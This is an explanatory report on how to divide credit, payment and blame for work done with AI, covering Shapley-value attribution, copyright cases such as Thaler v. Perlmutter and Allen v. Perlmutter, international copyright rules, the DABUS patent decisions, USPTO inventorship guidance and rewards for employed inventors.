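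With teams of AI agents, researchers can at least rerun the work with a member missing. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that these reruns take a lot of computation and give unstable results, because every removal changes what the later agents read and so what they write. Their method uses only the original run. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back through the messages to the agents it came from, and works out which sets of agents would have been enough to support it. The method then splits each point's value using the Shapley rule. On medical questions answered by three agents, it needed 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every group of agents, and it ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement.

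This approach saves money by crediting agents for material that reached the answer, whereas the original Shapley value depends on what would have happened without them. Jiang and colleagues found cases where the two methods gave different results because an agent supplied little of the content but its failure did a lot of damage. A human checker could easily be in that position. The researchers also say there is no uniquely correct way to draw the links between messages, although links drawn by different models led to similar shares in their tests.

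Weighting every order equally is also a choice. One could argue for counting only the order with the consultant first, which gives the consultant $200, because the consultant writes the brief before the AI drafts anything. One could also argue for the order with the AI first, which gives the consultant $300, because the checking comes after the draft. *What Is a Skill Worth?* describes a wider family of rules that can weight the orders unequally. For this report, any such rule gives the consultant between $200 and $300, so the weights matter much less than the value of the AI alone.

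### A test on generated images

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, tried to divide the value of AI-generated images among everything that contributed to them, including the person's work. They built a chain of models using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, and small add-ons that adapt it to a new style or subject. The contributions included training images, models, prompts and "builder effort", which is human work such as tuning settings, improving prompts, deciding how to combine models, repeating attempts and selecting the best result.

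To value every group of parties, they generated images with only that group's ingredients and had another model score how closely these resembled the finished image in content and style. They then showed 100 volunteers interested in AI and art the finished images and typical outputs from each source, and asked them to judge the contributions.

In one stage, a person merged three models to make an image in which one of the intended styles, claymation, hardly showed. These are the shares:

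| Contributor | Plain Shapley value | Adjusted version (AME) | Volunteers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Builder effort | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Ancient-style base model | 0.234 | 0.251 | 0.270 |
| Face add-on | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| Claymation add-on | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The match is weak evidence that the method finds the right shares, because the method was tuned to agree with people. Shi and colleagues used human judgments to choose how much the adjusted version reduces the credit that weak contributors get from small groups. When they searched over settings for this same image, the lowest error they found was 0.047, which is also the error they report for the method. They also fitted the settings that discount earlier stages to the volunteers' judgments. The whole evaluation used two images, and a real test would need new images and new raters.

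The plain Shapley figure of 0.631 doesn't depend on those settings, so it is somewhat better evidence, but it does depend on how the researchers treated incomplete groups. When valuing the training of a model, for example, they gave a base model without human effort a value of zero because it lacks direction. That is the same kind of assumption that raises the consultant's share from $250 to $600. When the base model was missing, they substituted a standard one, so "absent" didn't mean the same thing for every party. The volunteers also saw builder effort presented through comparisons with and without it, which may have nudged them towards thinking about marginal contribution.

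In one stage of making the other image, equal shares came closer to the volunteers' figures than AME did, with an error of 0.190 against 0.219, though AME got the ranking right. The paper also gives two different overall rank correlations with the volunteers for that image, 0.843 and 0.828.

### Other ways to divide the money

A consultant and an AI company could use a simpler rule, such as dividing the pay according to their costs. For example, the consultant's time might cost $190 and running the AI might cost $10.

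| Rule | Consultant | AI | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapley value | $250 | $750 | $1,000 |
| Marginal contribution | $300 | $800 | $1,100 |
| Marginal contribution, scaled to fit | $273 | $727 | $1,000 |
| Equal division | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| In proportion to cost | $950 | $50 | $1,000 |

Marginal contribution is the right figure for some decisions. A client deciding whether to pay for a consultant at all should look at the $300, because the report would be worth that much less without one. Scaling both marginal contributions down so that they add up to $1,000 gives a workable pay rule here, but not when either party could do the whole job alone, because both contributions are then zero.

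Equal division needs no estimates of what anyone could have done alone, which helps when those estimates are guesswork, but it is easy to manipulate by adding parties. Division by cost is easy to check against invoices and timesheets, but under it a slow consultant earns more than a fast one for the same report. The AI also gets almost nothing if the bill covers running the model but not developing it.

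These rules are closer in theory than the table suggests. If neither party could make anything alone, the Shapley value would also be $500 each. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), which designs a market for paying publishers whose articles feed AI answers, proves that two of its payment rules are Shapley values of different games. One rule splits the money equally, and the other pays whoever first reported the information. Readers therefore learn little from the claim that a payment follows the Shapley value until someone explains how the groups were valued. This also applies to payments to content sources, which the search company Parallel now bases on Shapley estimates, according to *Compensation Design* (2026).

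### Is the Shapley division fair?

The best argument for the Shapley value is that two people who accept its conditions and agree on the value of each possible group can't disagree about the shares. Nobody gains from claiming to have joined first or last, and the shares always add up to the money available. Serrano describes the Shapley value as a normative answer, based on the principle that those who contribute more to the groups they belong to should be paid more.

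The Shapley value also has some basis in bargaining. Serrano describes a procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in which one party is chosen at random to make an offer and may have to leave with nothing if the offer is rejected. In the simplest version for two parties, a rejected proposer always leaves. If the consultant is chosen, they can offer the AI's owner the $700 it could make alone and keep $300. If the owner is chosen, it can offer the consultant $200 and keep $800. On average the consultant gets $250. Real negotiations rarely give both sides an equal chance to make the offer. An AI company that sets its terms and never bargains would make every offer. And with more than two parties, some may do better by leaving together, so Shapley payments aren't generally stable, as *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) notes.

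The objection to the Shapley value is that it doesn't account for effort, need or desert. A consultant who worked all weekend gets the same $250 as one who finished in an hour, if the resulting values are the same. Including costs in the calculation doesn't change this. If we subtract $190 from the value of every group that includes the consultant and $10 from the value of every group that includes the AI, compute the shares of the profit, and then repay the costs, the consultant still gets $250.

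Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it is meant to measure contribution, and that a society can address need through taxes and benefits, and reward effort through hourly pay. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that the Shapley value alone doesn't determine what is fair.

A deeper objection is that the Shapley value takes ownership as given. In one of Shapley's own examples, a landlord owns a cornfield but does no work, and the peasants own no land. If every peasant adds the same amount to the harvest, the landlord gets half of it, however many peasants there are. This result depends on the assumption that nobody can farm without the landlord's permission. The $750 similarly depends on the assumption that the AI belongs to whoever controls it, and leaves open whether that party acquired it fairly from the people whose work trained it. Those people could be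 included in the division, but somebody would still have to decide that they belong in it.

Many people would also reject the condition that equal contributors get equal shares when one of them is a machine. In the survey by He and colleagues, knowledge workers generally gave an AI less credit than a human colleague for the same contribution. This may not matter much for money, since a company receives the AI's share. Recognition is different because Shapley's 1953 paper assumes that the parties can freely transfer value to one another, as they can with dollars, and a consultant can't transfer part of a reputation.

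### Responsibility for errors

The Shapley value suits dividing blame even less well than dividing recognition. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that it tends to assign more blame to whoever contributed more to the task, which may not match how people think about responsibility in joint work. They propose assigning blame based on both what each party caused and what it should have known.

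The framework starts by comparing people working alone with people working with an AI. If they make the wrong decision in 4% of cases alone and 6% with the AI, then bringing in the AI is to blame for the extra 2 percentage points. The framework reduces that figure if the AI saved time or money, and sets it to zero if the AI made errors less common.

For a particular error, they consider a system in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. The question is then whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake:

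- If not, the responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on.
- If so, and the AI had passed the case on, it falls on the person who decided.
- If so, but the AI had kept the case to itself, it again falls on the AI and the designer. Asking for help wouldn't have changed the outcome, but the AI should have asked anyway.

The last of these rules departs furthest from the Shapley value, which gives a share of zero to a party whose action made no difference to any outcome. The rule instead holds the AI side to a standard of conduct, much as an employer might discipline someone for skipping a safety check on a day when the check would have found nothing.

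The scheme fits the $1,000 report less well, because the consultant reads the whole draft, not just the passages the AI flags. In the earlier error, the draft puts a $4 million market at $40 million. If the consultant would have got the figure right working alone but trusts the draft and lets the error through, the error is avoidable under a literal reading of the definitions. The AI and the designer then bear the responsibility, and the careless consultant bears none. A contract for checking would also need a rule about what the consultant should have looked at.

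## When is a person the author of work made with AI?

Copyright, the right to stop others from copying a work, mostly sets a threshold instead of assigning percentages as the Shapley value does. In the United States, a human author has rights over the parts of a work they authored, and anyone may copy the parts that have no human author.

Suppose somebody writes 30% of a book's text, prompts an AI for the other 70%, chooses and arranges the passages it produces, and publishes the book.

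| What the person did | What US copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Wrote 30% of the text | Those words |
| Chose and arranged the AI's passages | The selection and arrangement, if creative, but not the passages |
| Prompted the AI for the other 70% | Nothing in the AI's text, though a creative enough prompt can have its own copyright |

A rival could copy and sell the AI's pages word for word, but not the whole book or the chapters the person wrote. This doesn't make the person a 30% owner of the book. If it sells for $20, copyright law doesn't assign $14 of that to the AI company or anyone else.

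The threshold also has little to do with value. A consultant who corrects the wrong market figure in the $1,000 report gets no copyright for it, however much the correction adds to the price, because nobody can own a fact. Checking a draft and finding nothing wrong earns none either. The US Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone doesn't earn protection, while even slight creativity can. So a consultant who rewrites the introduction in a livelier style would probably own some copyright.

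### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The leading American decision on AI authorship concerns a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register it with the US Copyright Office in 2019. He named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025.

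Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. The Act ties the length of protection to the author's life, lets a widow or children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. Not every author needs to have children, but together these rules make sense only if authors are human. Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee, since the law treats employers as authors when their staff create a work. The court answered that a human must still have created the work.

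The court left most of the practical questions open. It didn't decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, or how much AI involvement is too much when the applicant names a person as the author. It also didn't decide whether Thaler was the author because he built and used the machine, since he had told the Copyright Office that the AI made the picture autonomously and had raised his own role too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

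Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a legal commentary, predicts that the human-author rule will have little practical effect because an applicant can list whoever used the AI as the nominal author. That seems too strong, since the Copyright Office also rejects some claims that name a person, and the appeals court left those decisions in place.

### Why prompts don't suffice in the United States

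Two months earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) had concluded that prompts alone don't make the user an author, given the technology then available. Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In the Office's view, a prompt supplies the idea and the AI system determines most of the expression.

The Office compares this with commissioned work. An organisation that ordered a sculpture didn't become a joint author by giving the sculptor detailed suggestions. But a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his instructions. The Office thinks current AI systems are more like the sculptor than the printer.

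To illustrate, it asked Google's Gemini for a cat wearing glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added a long string of instructions about light and style. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood that the prompt requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, or the human hand that held the newspaper in the picture. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

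In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't make someone an author, because effort doesn't count and each attempt just produces more pictures to choose from. The Office doesn't count choosing one as authorship either. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that, similarly, someone who walks into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one hasn't painted it.

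Other scholars disagreed. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person should count as the author if the prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect that person's original conception. An American court had suggested in 1951 that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder into making an unplanned mark may adopt the result and own it. Some commenters pointed to Jackson Pollock, who couldn't control exactly where his paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock still chose the colours and layers and made every movement himself.

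That reply is convincing when the person claiming authorship typed only one sentence. It becomes less convincing as models follow instructions more closely, and the Office accepts that it could reach a different conclusion if users had more control over the output. The Office also notes that technical progress could weaken users' claims to authorship, because some systems rewrite prompts before acting on them.

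### What does count

A person's own work counts if it remains visible in the result. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand and had an AI turn it into a realistic image, *Rose Enigma*. The US Copyright Office registered the image, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. The registration does not cover the realistic lighting and depth that the AI added.

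Another applicant gave an AI system a photograph and had it apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, partly because the photograph was not clearly recognisable in it. India's copyright office had registered *Suryast* in 2020 with the AI as co-author, then issued a notice of withdrawal a year later.

Selecting and arranging material can also count as authorship. The copyright in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* covers the human-written text and the way the author combined it with the pictures, but not the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney made. Arranging only two or three items is generally not enough. Creative changes to an AI's output can count too, and the Office says that tools for redoing a chosen region of an image may give users enough control, depending on the case. Using AI only to brainstorm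 doesn't affect the copyright in what the person then writes.

People who work with AI can still register works under the American rule. The US Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025. A year later, it counted thousands of registrations for works made using AI.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen wants copyright in more than his own edits to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney, edited in Photoshop and enlarged. According to Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024), he applied to register it in 2022 and sued after the Copyright Office refused. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his court filing, in which he stresses that the image won a state art competition.

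The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Allen's attempt to register an image made with Midjourney. Allen said he entered prompts at least 624 times. The examiner was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he excluded the image that Midjourney had produced. Allen declined, so the Office refused the whole claim.

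Allen argues that he chose the scene, elements and tone and refined them over 600 times, and that photographers get copyright even when luck plays a part. He and the U.S. Copyright Office both rely on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. The Court allowed copyright in photographs that represent the photographer's own original conceptions, according to the Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). Allen takes this to mean that using a machine doesn't rule out authorship. The Office agrees, but points out that the photographer in that case had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and the light.

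The Copyright Office treats the 624 attempts as a sign that Allen lacked control. It says there is no evidence in the record that the first 623 influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. But the number alone doesn't support either side, because Allen may have refined the image step by step or may have kept trying until he liked a result.

One could test this by running the final prompt many times, because whatever appears in every picture is probably something the prompt determined. The recurring features might still amount only to an idea. The court record includes a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" that produced twelve pictures. All showed a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the shapes, shades and eyes differed. The Office couldn't run this test with Allen's prompt because he refused to reveal it, saying that doing so might be like explaining a magic trick.

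The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The law firm McBrayer reported that both sides had finished their written arguments and expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year.

A ruling in Allen's case might be narrow. The Copyright Office argues that the court should ask only whether its decision was reasonable on the evidence it had, and Allen could lose just because he refused to exclude the Midjourney image from his claim. The government also says the case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who can tell a model to move a lamp and change nothing else has more control than Allen had.

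### How other countries decide

In Li v. Liu (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had made a picture with Stable Diffusion was its author. He had selected over 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, which the court saw as evidence of his own intellectual work and personal expression. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and the same claim would probably fail in the United States.

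The same court rejected another user's claim in 2025 because the user had no original records of making the image and offered only a later re-creation. Allen's secrecy about his prompts would probably have hurt his claim in Beijing too.

Japan's 2024 guidelines list the amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the user's selection and any later changes as factors in deciding authorship. The US Copyright Office does not treat repeated attempts as relevant. South Korea's guidance is closer to the American position, since it allows protection for human changes and creative arrangement but not for the AI's output itself.

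Under EU law, a work is protected by copyright only if it is the author's "own intellectual creation". In a 2011 case about portrait photographs, the EU's Court of Justice explained that this means the author must have made free and creative choices that give the work a personal touch. A photographer can make such choices before, during and after taking the picture, and an AI user could in principle make them through prompts and edits. In a 2024 survey, however, EU member states said that AI-generated content qualifies only if the human input was significant, and most saw no need for a new kind of protection.

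The United Kingdom comes closest to giving the AI's part an owner. Its 1988 copyright law gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author, and it treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating them as the author. In the earlier example, this might cover the 70% of the book that came from the AI. It's unclear whether the user who wrote the prompts or the company that built the model made the arrangements. The government kept the rule in 2022, after finding no court decision that applied it to AI and no clear evidence that removing it would help or harm innovation. It opened a new consultation on the question in December 2024.

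### Is control the right test?

In *How Little Human Control Is Too Little For Copyright Claims*, Tsinghua University law professor Ge Jiang argues that a control test can deny protection to people who contribute a great deal. Jiang starts from the view that copyright exists to encourage creative work. A richer and more complex result probably contains more human creativity, so on that view it should usually strengthen the user's claim. Under a control test it weakens the claim, because the machine's contribution grows even faster than the user's.

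For example, a user might determine 20 of the 40 details in a simple picture and 60 of the 600 details in a complex one. The second picture contains three times as many of the user's choices, but the user's share is a tenth instead of a half. The surprisal score has the same problem with longer texts.

The objection applies mainly to prompts. American law protects visible human expression even when the AI added a lot around it. Kashtanova would have kept the rights to the drawing in *Rose Enigma* even if the AI had added a whole city behind it. But Jiang has a point about the user who determined 60 details through prompts, who may get no rights.

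Jiang would have courts require more proof of which parts came from a human when a user wants more protection. A user who only wants to stop exact copies would need less proof than one who wants to stop similar pictures. This partly answers an objection from the scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who say that letting people own whatever output they adopt would effectively give them rights in ideas. If the right covers only close copies, anyone else can still use the same idea to make a different picture.

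Jiang's reasoning about complexity is weaker. Complex content may be very unlikely to arise twice, but an image generator's randomness can make a picture unique without any help from the user, so uniqueness alone doesn't establish which details came from the person.

Defenders of the present rule also appeal to incentives. In comments collected by the U.S. Copyright Office, Xiyin Tang and colleagues argue that AI works take much less time and effort than most human ones, so the people who make them need copyright less to recover their costs. The AI company Hugging Face says the hope of owning a model's output drives little or no innovation in generative AI. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, fears that protection would encourage a flood of AI material and leave human authors unable to earn a living.

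These arguments don't fully answer Jiang. Hugging Face is talking about the people who build AI, while Jiang is talking about the people who use it. Little effort is a good reason not to protect a picture made from a one-sentence prompt, but it doesn't apply to a picture that took weeks. The Authors Guild's fear is plausible, but it is a prediction. None of these arguments measures whether people would make fewer complex works with AI if they couldn't own them, which is the most important question.

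Cao's test is whether a person's reasons shape the work. This is also a test of control, though Cao offers it as a theory of authorship, not a rule for courts. The person can form and change those reasons while working with the AI, so they needn't have pictured the result in advance. But they must be able to reject the system's default direction and steer the work elsewhere. It seems better to ask whether Allen did that than how many prompts he used, but answering would require a detailed record of his reasons as well as his prompts.

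### Reasons to overstate the human part

Applicants for U.S. copyright registration have to tell the Copyright Office if a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI material, and exclude that material from their claim. A short description of the material is enough. The Office says disclosure keeps the public record accurate, which matters because courts presume that the facts on a registration certificate are true.

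But the Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. Allen's application named him as the only author and didn't mention AI. The Office found out because the picture had attracted national media attention, which most books and consulting reports won't get.

Honest applicants give up valuable protection. Suppose that protection for the whole book would be worth $10,000 to the person who made it, and protection for the 30% plus the arrangement $4,000. If an applicant who got caught lost all protection, claiming everything would still be worth more on average as long as the chance of getting caught was below 60%. Further penalties would lower that figure. Courts can invalidate a registration when the applicant knowingly claimed someone else's material, but somebody has to discover the false claim first, and the finished text is rarely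 enough to prove who wrote which part.

Thaler's case shows that candour can put an applicant at a disadvantage. He said that his machine had made the picture without him, and the Copyright Office refused to register it. An applicant who did not mention the software might have received a certificate.

Jiang argues that dropping the control test would save the effort that now goes into mandatory disclosure. But anyone seeking broad protection in court would still gain by exaggerating the human contribution. Requiring original records, as the Beijing court did, makes exaggeration harder, but it also gives people a reason to produce records that look good.

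Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies using AI to write software are documenting their engineers' contributions and keeping people involved in high-value projects. This may improve people's work, but a person strengthens a copyright claim by changing the code or text, not by checking it and leaving it unchanged. An engineer or consultant who wants a stronger claim therefore has a reason to rewrite passages that were already fine.

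The companies are also relying more on trade secrets, which don't require a human author. Secrecy can protect software that runs on a company's own servers, but it wouldn't help the consultant once the client publishes the $1,000 report.

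## Who is the inventor when AI helped to make the invention?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years after the application. Unlike copyright, it can protect a working idea, even against people who later invent the same thing independently. The application lists numbered claims, each describing something the owner would control, such as a molecule or a way of making it.

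Copyright protects the person's part of a work and leaves the AI's part free to copy. Under patent law, by contrast, either the person gets the whole claim, including whatever the AI supplied, or nobody gets any of it.

### Conceiving an invention and carrying it out

In the United States, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and complete idea of it. The idea has to be a particular solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could make it work without extensive research.

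Building or testing an invention, which lawyers call "reduction to practice", doesn't by itself make someone an inventor. If an engineer designs a valve in full and a machinist spends months making it, the engineer is the only inventor.

Conception and reduction to practice are harder to separate in chemistry and biology, where often nobody can predict whether a molecule will work. Courts accept that an inventor sometimes has no complete idea until an experiment succeeds, in which case both happen at once. This matters a lot for drugs found with AI.

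### The DABUS decisions

Stephen Thaler, who also sought copyright in a picture made by his software, applied for patents in many countries and named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The inventions included a food container with a fractal wall.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases ruled that an AI system can't be an inventor, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The court said it wasn't deciding whether inventions that people make with AI's help can be patented.

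Thaler told the British authorities that he was not the inventor but was entitled to the patents because he owned the AI system DABUS. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). It held that an inventor must be a person and that an invention isn't a physical thing that automatically belongs to the owner of the machine that produced it. If Thaler had won, the companies that own AI systems might have had a claim to whatever those systems invent for customers.

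He did better in Germany and Switzerland, where he asked, as a fallback, to be named as the inventor himself. In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice let him add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court reasoned that no existing system searches for inventions without human preparation or influence, so a person can always be named as the inventor. That person's contribution must have significantly influenced the overall success. The court left open whether owning the system, training it, starting the search or choosing among its results would be enough.

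According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies as the inventor by contributing substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognising the result as an invention and applying for the patent. Thaler qualified partly because he had trained the AI system DABUS and given it data, as the law firm Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* explains.

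Only South Africa's patent office has accepted DABUS as an inventor, according to *Who can be an inventor?*, an account of the case by the Swiss university USI.

### Two American rules in two years

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has twice told its examiners how to treat inventions made with AI. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), issued in February of that year, borrowed a test for joint inventors from the 1998 case *Pannu v. Iolab*. Each person must meet all three of its conditions, known as the Pannu factors:

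1. The person contributed in some significant way to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention.
2. The contribution was not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention.
3. The person did more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field.

Courts use these factors when several people worked on an invention together. The USPTO applied them to one person working with an AI, in effect treating the AI as a collaborator that could not be named as an inventor. The person had to contribute significantly to every claim, so an applicant could lose the claim to a molecule but keep the claim to a new way of making it.

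The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* withdrew the office's earlier guidance in full in November 2025. An AI isn't a person, so when one person works with an AI, there is no question of joint inventorship, and the Pannu factors, which test for it, don't apply. Examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention. The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and says they remain tools even when they generate ideas. If several people worked on the invention, the Pannu factors still apply to them.

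Lawyers disagree about how much the USPTO's November 2025 guidance changed. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law is the same and that a new administration has told examiners to be more favourable to applicants. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call it a significant policy shift. Both could be right, because the USPTO can't change the law by issuing guidance, but its examiners follow the guidance and few patents reach a court.

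As written, the 2025 test could even be stricter than the 2024 test. Someone who supplied half of an idea could pass the 2024 test if that contribution was significant, but the 2025 test requires the person to have had the complete idea, including every feature in the claim. The 2025 test is lenient only if the person is allowed to adopt the AI's ideas as their own.

For inventions made with AI's help, the USPTO relies partly on an 1853 Supreme Court decision about Samuel Morse and the telegraph. The Court held that it made no difference whether an inventor got information from books or from talking to scientists. But Morse used what he learned to make something new, and someone who copies a complete invention from an AI's answer hasn't obviously done that.

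### A chemist and 200 molecules

Suppose a chemist asks an AI for molecules that block a certain protein. The AI proposes 200. The chemist makes and tests them, and recognises that one works.

Under the 2024 rule, stating the goal would not make the chemist an inventor, but writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution might. Recognising the successful molecule would not necessarily be enough, especially if any competent chemist would see that it was useful.

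The chemist's best argument for being an inventor was the experiment. The USPTO accepted that a successful experiment on an AI's output could show a significant contribution, even if the person had no complete idea of the invention beforehand. It cited a 2020 case in which a researcher became a joint inventor of a cancer treatment partly by finding sequences with an automated search tool and then testing which tumours produced a certain protein. That researcher had discovered something about the biology of the disease, whereas a chemist who puts 200 samples through a standard test might learn only which one passed. It is therefore uncertain whether the chemist would count as an inventor under the 2024 rule.

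Under the 2025 rule, the chemist hasn't conceived an invention by having an untested list of molecules, because hoping that a molecule will work isn't conception. After the tests, the chemist knows the structure of a molecule that works and can describe it in detail. On one reading, the chemist conceived the invention when the experiment succeeded.

On another reading, the chemist found the molecule on a list rather than thinking of it. Courts have held that a person who learns of someone else's invention and appreciates its value hasn't conceived it. But those cases involved a human rival with a better claim, and the chemist has no such rival.

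The USPTO would probably grant the patent under the 2025 rule, because examiners presume that the named inventor is the right one and the use of AI does not by itself give them a reason to doubt it. It is less clear that the patent would survive in court.

Changing what the person does changes the answer:

| What the person does | February 2024 rule | November 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| States the goal and tests nothing | Probably not an inventor | Probably not an inventor |
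| Tests the 200 and recognises the one that works | Uncertain, but the experiment may count | Probably an inventor, if adopting the AI's idea counts as conception |
| Redesigns the molecule to make it work | Probably an inventor of the new version | Probably an inventor of the new version |
| Trains an AI to solve this particular problem | Possibly an inventor, even if somebody else runs the tests | Not addressed separately, so it depends on conception |

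Testing can help the chemist get a patent, whereas the consultant gets no copyright for confirming that a draft is correct. But the tests must find a molecule that works. A chemist who correctly shows that all 200 molecules fail gets no patent, even though the work may save the company from a very expensive mistake.

### If nobody conceived the invention

In 2024, the USPTO told examiners to reject any claim to which no person had contributed significantly. The applicant then had to cancel or amend the claim, and naming somebody else as the inventor wasn't enough. The 2025 guidance doesn't specify what happens if nobody conceived the invention. Since US law still requires a human inventor, there should still be no valid patent, and anyone who learns of the invention may use it unless another right covers it. A company could keep a manufacturing process secret instead, but rivals can often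 analyse a drug once it is on sale.

Examiners will rarely find out what the AI contributed, because inventors sign a declaration and the USPTO presumes it is true. A competitor sued for infringement has much more reason to demand the AI logs, perhaps years later, after the company has spent heavily on the drug. Companies therefore have a reason to document and exaggerate the human contribution, as with copyright.

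### What employed inventors receive

Most chemists work for companies that will own the patent. In the United States, contracts generally determine whether the inventor gets anything beyond a salary. Germany, Japan and China give employed inventors a legal claim to a reward. None of these three countries sets aside a separate share for an AI, so using one affects the inventor's reward indirectly.

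Germany's Employee Inventions Act requires reasonable compensation, and non-binding government guidelines from 1959 provide a formula. One common method starts with the royalty that an outside company would pay. If the drug sells for $10 million and a normal royalty is 3%, the invention is worth $300,000. The inventor gets a percentage of that based on points for three things: who identified the problem, how much the company helped to solve it (more help means fewer points), and the inventor's duties and position.

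Suppose a chemist has nine points, which gives a share of 18%, or $54,000. Under the guidelines, an inventor gets fewer points when the company's equipment contributed substantially to the solution, and an AI system that the company pays for would presumably count. If the chemist lost two points for using one, the share would fall to 13%, or $39,000.

The chemist might still be better off working with the AI than with a human colleague. If a colleague had proposed the molecules, the chemist and the colleague might have been joint inventors. Splitting the $54,000 equally would give the chemist $27,000, which is $12,000 less than the chemist gets when the AI proposes them.

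In Japan, an employee's invention can belong to the employer from the start, but the employee is entitled to a reasonable benefit. Company rules usually set the amount. If those rules are unreasonable, a court considers the employer's profit and how much the employer contributed to the invention.

The employer's contribution can greatly affect how much an inventor is paid. In 2004, under an earlier version of the law, a Tokyo court put Shuji Nakamura's contribution to an important blue LED patent at 50% and ordered his former employer to pay him 20 billion yen. The next year, he settled for about 840 million yen after the appeal court proposed a figure based on a 5% contribution. An employer that pays for a powerful AI system could similarly argue that the chemist's percentage should be small.

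China lets employers and employees agree on the reward for an invention, and sets minimums for when they have no agreement. For an invention patent, the employer must pay a bonus of 4,000 yuan and a share of the income from the invention, such as at least 5% of the yearly operating profit for three to five years when the company uses the invention itself. The minimums stay the same even if AI did much of the work, as long as the employee still counts as the inventor.

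In all three countries, the reward requires a human inventor. If nobody qualifies, the company loses the patent and the chemist loses the reward, so neither has much reason to question the chemist's claim to be the inventor.

### Should anyone own an invention that no person conceived?

Thaler argued in Japan that patents exist to develop industry, so the law should cover inventions that an AI makes autonomously. He added that excluding them would encourage people to name false inventors. Nobody could then challenge such a patent on the ground that it was taken from the true inventor, because there would be no such person.

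Japan's Intellectual Property High Court (2025) accepted that existing law might have these problems but said the legislature would have to solve them. It also raised the possibility that patents on AI inventions should differ from ordinary ones. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation that works on software and law.

India's patent office refused Thaler's application six weeks later, according to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position*. China's top court has also reinforced the rule that inventors must be human, according to ip fray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule*. Thaler's own challenge was still pending before a Beijing court at the time.

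The main argument against patents on inventions made without human ingenuity is that patents exist to encourage that ingenuity, and a machine needs no encouragement. In 2024, the USPTO also warned that such patents could restrict access to technology and hinder later human inventors. An AI that proposes 200 molecules in an afternoon could propose millions, though to patent them its owner would still have to pay fees and show that each claimed molecule is useful.

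Machines don't need an incentive to invent, but the people who pay for the machines and the tests still respond to incentives. A drug needs expensive trials before it reaches patients, whether a person or an AI thought of the molecule, and a company may not pay for them if rivals can copy the drug as soon as it is approved. This is probably the best argument for some kind of protection for inventions made with AI.

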